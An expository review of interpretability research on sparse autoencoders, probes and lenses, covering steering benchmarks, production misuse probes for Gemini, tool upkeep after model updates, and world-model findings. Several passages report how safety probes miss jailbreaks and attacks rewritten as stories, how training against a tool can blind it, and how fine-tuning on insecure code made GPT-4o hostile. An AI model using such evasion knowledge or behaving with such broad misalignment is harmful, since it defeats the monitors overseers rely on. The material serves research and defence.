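In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with tags that users had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They ignored tags with too few posts, removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and label for each site.

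They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents. For several of the sites, the average score was about equal to the one AxBench reports for LoRA and below the score for prompting. But on the rating for including the concept, the SAEs scored almost as high as prompting, so most of the labels correctly described what the latents do to the output. Omitting the check on a latent's effect made only a modest difference.

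This is good evidence that some SAE latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. It does not show that SAEs can compete on AxBench's original task of steering toward 500 given concepts, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose their best latents and tested only the concepts those latents matched. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts are easier.

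LoRA is also a fairly weak baseline. On Gemma 2 9B it scored about 0.6 in AxBench, compared with about 0.77 for another form of fine-tuning and 1.07 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B and could not steer that model well.

They tuned the steering strength separately for each latent and describe this as a difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for every concept as well. The labels and the choice of latents therefore seem more likely to explain the improvement.

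Even successful steering has side effects. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

### Probes in a deployed product

Ordinary probes did well enough in these tests to interest people who run language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having another language model read every request instead can double the cost of running the system. A probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed, and the researchers estimate it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as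 using the second model.

The main difficulty was long inputs, which can reach about a million tokens. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 2 and each harmless token a score of −1, and flags any text with an average above zero. If a 100-token prompt contains 50 harmful tokens, the average is 0.5 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack.

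Taking the highest score anywhere in the text solves this problem, but it gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm when the text is very long. Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest of these averages. Their probe also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it is no longer linear.

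They trained this probe and the others below on short prompts only:

| Classifier | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
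| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines nine kinds of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Other weights could change the ranking. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its weighted error to 2.38%, but took 22 times as much compute.

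Combining the two approaches gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. A cascade of this kind could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars were wide and most overlapped.

No method was close to secure. When a language model rewrote attacks as part of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their figures come from test sets, not live traffic, but the findings informed the probes Google has put into the public version of Gemini.

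### Discovering concepts or acting on them

After their harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They based this decision on several disappointing results, including those on SAE probing and AxBench, and on known faults such as absorption. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat simple methods should not be so hard to find.

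The Google DeepMind team made this a general policy in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards a longer-term safety goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

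The post illustrates this with the team's own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but they now think they learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They say they learned far more from practical tasks. Overall, they consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but think a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

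Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* on the same distinction. Detection and steering tasks start with a named concept, whereas discovery tasks involve finding one, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. They point out that SAEs lost to simpler methods in detection and steering but have done well in discovery.

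They also explain why the losses are unsurprising. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation does, and it usually contains less. Prompting works well for steering because developers have trained models to follow instructions. Neither prompting nor probing the activations directly can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

The distinction fits the results well, but SAEs should also be compared with baselines on discovery. Once the researchers knew how to look, logistic regression could find the same faults in datasets as an SAE. A reply in the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post says it is still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other methods, especially those that don't need access to a model's activations.

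A successful discovery may also be about the data rather than the model. If a latent for questions predicts clicks on headlines, we learn something useful about headlines, whether or not the language model uses the latent. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about their own success with question marks, which was a finding about their dataset.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, sees most of the value of interpretability elsewhere, including in cases where people know which concept they care about but cannot get data that isolates it. For example, he and his collaborators worked on a classifier that inferred people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They reduced this reliance by finding and removing the relevant SAE latents, without using any examples labelled by gender.

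Deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. He still thinks the approach could help where no such simple method exists. One respondent doubts that such cases will be common, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers have made plenty of progress towards simple and faithful accounts of how a network carries out a task. Google DeepMind wants to judge this work by its results on tasks too, but does not say it should stop. Such tests could undervalue research that only becomes useful once it is nearly complete, but without them it is hard to tell whether the research is progressing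 slowly or not at all.

### What losing to a baseline proves

When an SAE performs worse than a simpler method on a task, that is a good reason not to use it for that task, but weaker evidence about whether it describes the model correctly. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not help a sparse probe generalise better than an ordinary probe.

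A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones in 100 independent ways, each difference is small (0.3 standard deviations), and the SAE has a perfect latent for each. If the latents' values are normally distributed, a probe that adds up all 100 has an AUROC of 0.98. Limiting the probe to 16 latents lowers the AUROC to 0.80, even though every latent is perfect.

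A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would not have worried them, but that a large one suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. The SAE was not much help with a task that matters, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE failed to learn it.

Marks's objection does not apply to some of the experiments, and we learn more about the SAE from these than from its ranking. The linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction had no limit on latents and still generalised worse, so the SAE had lost relevant information. The "living room" latent did not respond to French, so its description was wrong regardless of the baseline's score.

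Outperforming simpler methods on a practical task would not prove much about understanding either. Counting words involves no model, yet it was far better at detection than the SAEs' described latents. The Gemini probes are useful because they cost little to run and have low error rates, and Google can use them without knowing which properties of a request they respond to.

Another commenter on the DeepMind post raises a problem with using human labels as the standard. A model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical to it. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, but would better predict what the model does. The commenter suggests testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. Smith and colleagues' test could not show whether SAEs can do this,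 because they labelled a harmful request as harmful whether or not Gemma refused it.

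## What has to be rebuilt when the model changes

Developers often change their models. They may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), train a successor from scratch, or adopt a new architecture. Each of these steps alters the model's activations, so a tool made for the old model may stop working properly.

Several parts of a tool can go out of date. Its weights may no longer fit the activations. A latent's label may no longer describe the text that activates it. A threshold, such as the score at which a probe raises an alarm, may end up too high or too low. The evidence so far suggests roughly this division between what researchers can keep and what they must redo:

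| Change | Lens | Probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light compression | Keep, or recompute cheaply | Keep the direction, reset the threshold | Keep the weights, spot-check the labels and the number of active latents |
| Fine-tuning | Try the old tuned lens, recompute the J-lens | Retrain on the same labelled texts, reset the threshold | Keep the weights or train them briefly, retest the labels |
| New version trained from scratch | Refit | Retrain on the same labelled texts, reset the threshold | Retrain, perhaps from converted weights, and relabel |
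| New architecture | Refit, perhaps with new rules for derivatives | Retrain on the same labelled texts, reset the threshold | Retrain, perhaps with a modified recipe, and relabel |

Researchers also have to validate each tool again, because their earlier experiments tested the old model. They can reuse the design of those experiments but not the results.

### What a full set of tools costs

Of these tools, SAEs take by far the most resources to rebuild. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024). McDougall and colleagues followed with a suite for Gemma 3, and the Qwen team at Alibaba released its own suite in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

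| Suite | Models | Number of SAEs | Published costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, mainly the 2B and 9B models | Over 2,000 | 4–16 billion training tokens per SAE, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of stored activations |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Over 4,500 | Over 1 trillion trained parameters, about 110 petabytes of stored data |
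| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | 544 | No token count or compute figure |

These counts include SAEs that differ only in sparsity. The last two come from multiplying the numbers of layers, widths and other settings in each suite's list.

According to Google DeepMind (2024), the first suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Storing activations takes a lot of space because each token produces thousands of numbers at every layer. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes per number take up about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues still found it at least ten times cheaper to store activations for 10 to 100 days than to run the model again.

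A suite of SAEs can also have more parameters than the model it describes. For Qwen3.5-27B, a suite with one SAE at each of the 64 layers, each with about 82,000 latents and 5,120 dimensions, has roughly 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model. Relabelling costs much less. At Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million latents, describing all 5.2 million would cost about $1,000.

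A linear probe for the same model has 5,121 parameters, and Wu and colleagues paid less than a cent per concept for training examples. Fitting a J-lens also takes little compute. Ten prompts sufficed for Claude, and using that many on a model with 5,120 dimensions would require about 51,000 backward passes. These would process about 6.6 million tokens in total and cover every layer at once, whereas even the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs needed 4 billion tokens each.

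The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because a probe covers one property and an SAE may reveal thousands that nobody thought to label. Researchers who download a published suite also don't have to train the SAEs themselves, but they have to wait for someone to build it. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and McDougall and colleagues released the SAE suite for it that December.

Smaller efforts can fill some gaps. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes one developer's SAEs for all 64 layers of a later Qwen model. Each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens, all from coding text, so the SAEs may miss concepts that rarely occur in code.

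### Compression

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also takes into account how strongly each weight's input is usually active. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google DeepMind's existing SAEs to pruned models without retraining them. These are the results for Gemma 3 1B:

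| Model | Variance unexplained | Active latents per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| Half the weights removed by Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Half the weights removed by magnitude | 7.7% | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people can keep their SAEs after moderate pruning with Wanda. But the perplexity results show that Gemma 3 is useless once half its weights are pruned. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens would score about 262,000. The magnitude-pruned model predicts text worse than that, yet the SAE still explains over 92% of the variance in its activations. One possible reason is that a few dominant directions account for most of the variance and survive pruning.

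A lighter setting on Gemma 2 2B is more relevant to practice. Removing 30% of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 410 to 489, and the variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 26.7% to 28.3%. (Borobia and colleagues think the high starting perplexity comes from using short texts.)

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with new ones trained on Wanda-pruned versions of those models. The original SAEs did about as well as the new ones. On a measure of how well an SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect, the original SAE for one layer's attention output in Gemma scored 0.852 and the retrained one scored 0.824. The original SAE scored 0.821 after a quarter of its own weights were removed.

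Lower numerical precision is another form of compression. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 and its SAEs with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers and found a negligible effect on the loss. Many deployed models use 4 or 8 bits, which could change the activations more.

#### Which latents survive pruning

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for latents that matched those of the unpruned model. When the pruning method Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 67% of latents had a match. Rarely active latents had a match much more often than frequently active ones. The researchers think this is because pruning spares specialised features.

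Rare latents may match simply because neither copy moved far from its starting point. Each SAE in these comparisons used the same random seed as the reference SAE, so the two probably started from the same weights, and training changes rare latents less often. When the seeds differed, fewer than 4% of latents matched, even on the same model.

Removing a surviving latent from the unpruned Gemma 3 changed the output distribution about as much as removing one that did not survive (a KL divergence of 0.695 against 0.696). This is weak evidence that the two groups are equally important, because the test replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction before removing the latent. The SAE's error probably caused most of the change in both cases.

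### Fine-tuning

Developers usually build a chat model by training a base model on general text and then fine-tuning it to hold conversations. Many published SAEs are trained only on the base model. *Qwen-Scope* does this for six of its seven models, so anyone studying the chat versions of those six has to rely on the base-model SAEs still working after fine-tuning.

By the usual measures, SAEs often transfer well from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Lieberum and colleagues put SAE reconstructions into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B while it processed its own responses. SAEs from the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model, though they did somewhat worse on unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones with little effect on next-token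 prediction. If so, a base-model SAE could miss the very features that an auditor of the fine-tuned model wants to find, without raising the average loss much.

Earlier tests in 2024 gave similar results for Mistral 7B. A base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10 nats and a chat SAE by 0.08, though the base SAE explained less of the variance (61% versus 69%). These figures exclude a few extreme activations, under 1% of the total, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens largely fixed this, whereas training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million. Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights an unusual amount.

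McDougall and colleagues used this kind of brief retraining for every chat SAE in Gemma Scope 2. They started each one from the corresponding base SAE and trained it further on the chat model's responses.

Lenses and probes can also remain partly usable after fine-tuning. The tuned lens for LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of that model. Cooney and colleagues' lie probes still tended to rank lies above honest answers in models trained to deceive, but one probe's threshold had become almost useless. In such a case, a new threshold might restore some of the accuracy while keeping the probe's direction unchanged.

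#### Why good reconstruction does not preserve labels

Suppose an SAE has a latent with direction (1, 0) labelled "Texas" and one with direction (0, 1) labelled "capital city", and further training then swaps the two coordinates in the model's activations. A text about Texas that used to give the activation (2, 0) now gives (0, 2). The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly, but the two labels are now wrong.

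Fine-tuning usually changes the old weights only a little, so a subtler shift is more plausible than anything so drastic. For instance, a latent for violent requests might begin to respond to everything the new model has learned to refuse, and the reconstruction error might not change in that case either. Researchers therefore have to retest the labels they rely on in the new model and repeat any interventions.

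Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used frozen SAEs to trace what fine-tuning changes. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations on the same texts before and after. This table shows the average cosine similarity for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, after 2,000 training examples:

| Layer | Activations | Latents of the frozen SAE |
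|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Both columns can be right. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because the first coordinate is much larger than the others. If the SAE supplies the 10 through its fixed offset and has one latent for each of the other coordinates, the latents change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.

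Frozen SAEs can therefore detect changes that raw similarity misses. They can also exaggerate small changes, since a latent with a threshold of 0.7 switches off when its score falls from 0.71 to 0.69. So the 0.557 does not mean that nearly half of the model's concepts changed.

Chopra then added the main directions of change to the original activations and recorded which latents switched on or off. Some of these latents were unrelated to the task, which suggests that fine-tuning has side effects. The latents' labels came from Neuronpedia and describe them before fine-tuning, so they are a reasonable guide to what fine-tuning disturbed, but not to what the latents respond to afterwards.

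### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that can learn one set of latents for two models at once. Researchers run both models on the same text and feed both activations to a shared encoder. Each latent $j$ gets a single activity $f_j$ but a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}} + b^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} + b^{\mathrm{chat}}.$$

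If a latent's direction for the base model has a length near zero, the latent seems to be used only in the chat model. Researchers initially took these "chat-only" latents to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents are artefacts of the original sparsity penalty,

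$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

One artefact is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.4$. As in the earlier ReLU example, the penalty reduces each strength by 0.2, or to zero if the strength is below 0.2. The chat direction ends up with length 0.8 and the base direction with length 0, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model already had it.

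The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together add $\lambda$ each, for the same total, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent over the pair.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with this penalty on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents. They then measured how much of each latent's contribution they could find in the base model's reconstruction and in its reconstruction error, and found that most of the latents were not specific to the chat model.

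The researchers then trained a new crosscoder with BatchTopK, which does not penalise the lengths of the directions. Only a limited number of latents can be active, and a pair of duplicates uses two of them where a shared latent uses one, so training discourages duplication. In the new crosscoder, most chat-only latents passed the test. Their meanings included false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The boundary between "new" and "shared" still depends on the cut-offs the researchers chose, but the result shows that a better training method can fix a serious error in a tool.

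Crosscoders do not avoid rebuilding, since researchers must train one for each pair of models. A crosscoder also gives each latent the same activation in both models. If fine-tuning makes a concept active on different texts, the change can only appear as extra latents or reconstruction error.

### New versions and new architectures

There is no reason to expect a successor trained from scratch to store its concepts along the same directions as the old model, and its activations may have a different number of dimensions. SAE weights from the old model therefore won't work on the new one unchanged, though researchers may be able to convert them if the two models organise their concepts in similar ways.

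Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, convert tools between models of different sizes. They run both models on the same text and fit an affine map, which is a matrix $A$ plus an offset $c$:

$$h_{\mathrm{large}} \approx A\,h_{\mathrm{small}} + c.$$

A direction $d$ in the small model then corresponds to $Ad$ in the large one. Chen and colleagues found that small and large models represent concepts in very similar ways. Starting from a converted SAE could halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model, and converted probes and steering directions worked about as well as ones made directly for it. Some kinds of features transferred better than others, so a particular label may no longer be correct even if the average result is good.

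The map also cannot cover all of a larger model's space. If the small model has 2,048 dimensions and the large one 4,096, the converted directions span at most half of the larger space. Finding anything the large model stores only outside that span requires new training.

Researchers can reuse an SAE's training method on a new architecture more easily than its weights. The Qwen team used the same pipeline for ordinary models and for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. The team had to filter out extreme activations, which were most common in two of the ordinary models. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* describes an SAE for a hybrid architecture, trained on 200 million tokens with Gao and colleagues' TopK method. The method may be harder to apply to designs that differ more from current models, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers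 as an open problem.

A tool can also go out of date because developers use it in training. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, penalises certain latents during fine-tuning to stop a model from switching languages unexpectedly. Training a model against a tool's readout can make the readout uninformative, because the model may learn to change the readout without changing the behaviour.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

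Outside researchers can't rebuild these tools for a model whose activations they can't see. They often study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested part of this assumption on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In their main test, each model read a passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. The researchers recorded the log-odds of the answer,

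$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}),$$

then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much $\ell$ changed. For each pair of models they computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can account for.

Between open and closed models, the median $r^2$ was 0.669 for the log-odds but only 0.404 for the effects of removing sentences from the passage. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of it. The gap narrowed when the comparison was limited to questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed when both models answered correctly, so the 0.669 partly reflects agreement on easy questions. An $r^2$ of 0.404 is still low for someone who wants to explain one model by studying another.

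Attention patterns agreed closely across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but they explained almost none of the variation in how much each sentence mattered (a median of 0.005). An auditor could therefore find the same attention pattern in two models and learn very little about what drives either model's answer.

The effects of removing sentences matched most closely between two closely related models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, with an $r^2$ of 0.826. An open model may therefore be a useful stand-in for a near relative. Chlenski and colleagues could not test Claude or GPT-5, which do not give users the necessary probabilities. They also could not look inside any closed model, so their results are not direct evidence about whether an SAE latent or a probe direction would have a counterpart in one.

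### A barrier or an expense?

Retraining the tools' weights is an engineering expense. The same methods have worked across several generations and designs of models, and researchers can often reuse old weights or start from them. A full suite takes 15% of the compute used to train a 9-billion-parameter model, which is too expensive for most academic groups but affordable for a large developer. Many investigations need tools for only a few layers, which cost far less.

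The work of validation is harder to reduce, because researchers will always have to recheck the tools after a substantial change to the model. This becomes a barrier only when a developer updates a model faster than anyone can test the tools, or when a user needs assurance on the day a model is released. For outsiders studying closed models, the barrier is lack of access, and reducing the work the tools require would not remove it.

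## What the tools have shown about how language models work

Despite their faults, these tools have contributed to several findings about language models. In each of the five cases below, researchers used a tool to find evidence that a model represents something, then changed the activations to test whether the model uses it.

### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, so it might have learned only which moves tend to follow others.

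Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, with errors on about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes made errors on more than 20%. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output was a board that differed in one square. The new board had different legal moves, so they could check whether the model's predictions changed to match. Judged against the new board, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so memory of similar games can't explain the result.

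The success of the edits did not mean that the model stored the board in the way the probe read it. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that it records whether a disc belongs to the current player, which is why linear readouts work so much better with the labels "my stone" and "your stone", as mentioned earlier. A small example shows why linear probes for colour do badly. Suppose one coordinate is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and another is 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent:

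| Turn coordinate | Disc coordinate | Owner | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Black) | 1 | Current player | Black |
| 1 (Black) | −1 | Opponent | White |
| −1 (White) | 1 | Current player | White |
| −1 (White) | −1 | Opponent | Black |

A linear probe can read the owner from the second coordinate alone. The colour is the product of the two coordinates, so a nonlinear probe can compute it, but a linear probe can't because it only takes a weighted sum. Once Nanda and colleagues had the right labels, they could change the model's moves with a much simpler edit, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer.

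*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that these edits work mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It hypothesizes that the model may be able to rely on surface statistics late in a game, when few continuations remain. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the edits that the board representation "causally determines the model's outputs", which is too strong for some stages of the game.

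In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board without using labels, with up to 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that language models trained on Othello tend to learn the board layout, though accuracy alone doesn't show that they all use it.

*MetaOthello* (2026) studies models trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. For one pair of versions, the probe directions were only moderately similar, yet the probe for the classic game could edit boards in the other version about as accurately. Comparing only the directions would have underestimated how much the two games shared. Neither the probes nor the edits explain how the model works out the board from the list of moves.

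### English or shared concepts

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) to study Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained mostly on English text. When they prompted a model to translate a French word into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English word a higher score than the Chinese one. The Chinese word scored higher only in the later layers.

One natural explanation is that the model translates everything into English first. Wendler and colleagues preferred another, that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no single language but are closer to English than to other languages. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations, because it can only show a concept as a word in some language.

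Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the concept of a flower, and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The unembedding has the row (1.1, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for 花, the Chinese word for flower.

| Layer | Activation | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0) | **1.1** | 1 |
| Late | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 | **1.5** |

The lens shows English and then Chinese, although the middle layer contains nothing about either language. "Flower" ranks first there only because the concept has a slightly larger weight in the row for "flower". Nanda raises a similar concern about the J-lens. English tokens may have somewhat longer vectors in the unembedding, which would give them more extreme scores and put them at the top of the list more often.

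Interventions give better evidence for shared concepts. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues patched activations from one translation prompt into another. They could change the concept without changing the output language, and vice versa. They also replaced the activation for a concept with its average over several source languages, and the model translated at least as well as before. If the model needed an English-specific version of the concept, mixing in other languages should have made its translations worse.

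Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same latents were active in the middle layers. The researchers could separately replace the operation (a synonym instead of an opposite), the word and the output language. They still thought English was privileged, because it seemed to be the model's default output language.

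Gurnee and colleagues showed that directions for English words can affect a Chinese answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they replaced these directions with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". This is evidence that the English readings are relevant to the answer. But Nanda points out that the English and Chinese directions for a word probably overlap, so editing one also partly edits the other.

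Nanda's group reproduced both the readings and the effects of the swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda thinks the evidence on balance favours English as Claude's default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. There is strong evidence that models share concepts between languages. How English those concepts are probably depends on the training text, and the lens may make them look more English than they are.

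### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to find latents for Texas that led to others promoting "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with ones for Georgia it answered "Atlanta".

Researchers studied how one language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latent, it used "habit" instead. In 25 poems, adding the latents for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word about 70% of the time.

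These successes come from a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Even in those cases, Lindsey and colleagues say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last position but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

Researchers have since used a second method to find similar steps in newer models. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude models 50 two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" They swapped the J-lens direction for the unspoken intermediate ("spider") with the direction for another item of the same kind, such as "ant". The answer that fitted the new intermediate became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

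As with "France" and "Paris" earlier, such a swap could work just because the directions for "spider" and "8" overlap. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than swapping the answer, which suggests Claude represents the spider before it works out the number of legs. Nanda's group could not establish this order in Qwen.

Other examples involve intermediates that are not facts:

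- **A plan for a rhyme.** The model completed a couplet with "the coming fight". After a swap from "fight" to "light" it wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.
- **A decision.** The model read a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, and learned that the last result made it happy or sad. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the next choice. Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result.
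- **A calculation.** For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. Patching experiments that did not rely on the J-lens confirmed the order.

Attempts to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results on Qwen failed, so it is unclear how widely these results apply. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also a modest kind of planning, and none of these experiments shows that a model pursues a plan across a long task.

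### Persona latents and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to do one specific bad thing can affect its behaviour much more broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

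In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in narrow fields such as health or car maintenance. They then compared the activity of the SAE's latents before and after fine-tuning, and steered with the latents whose activity had risen most.

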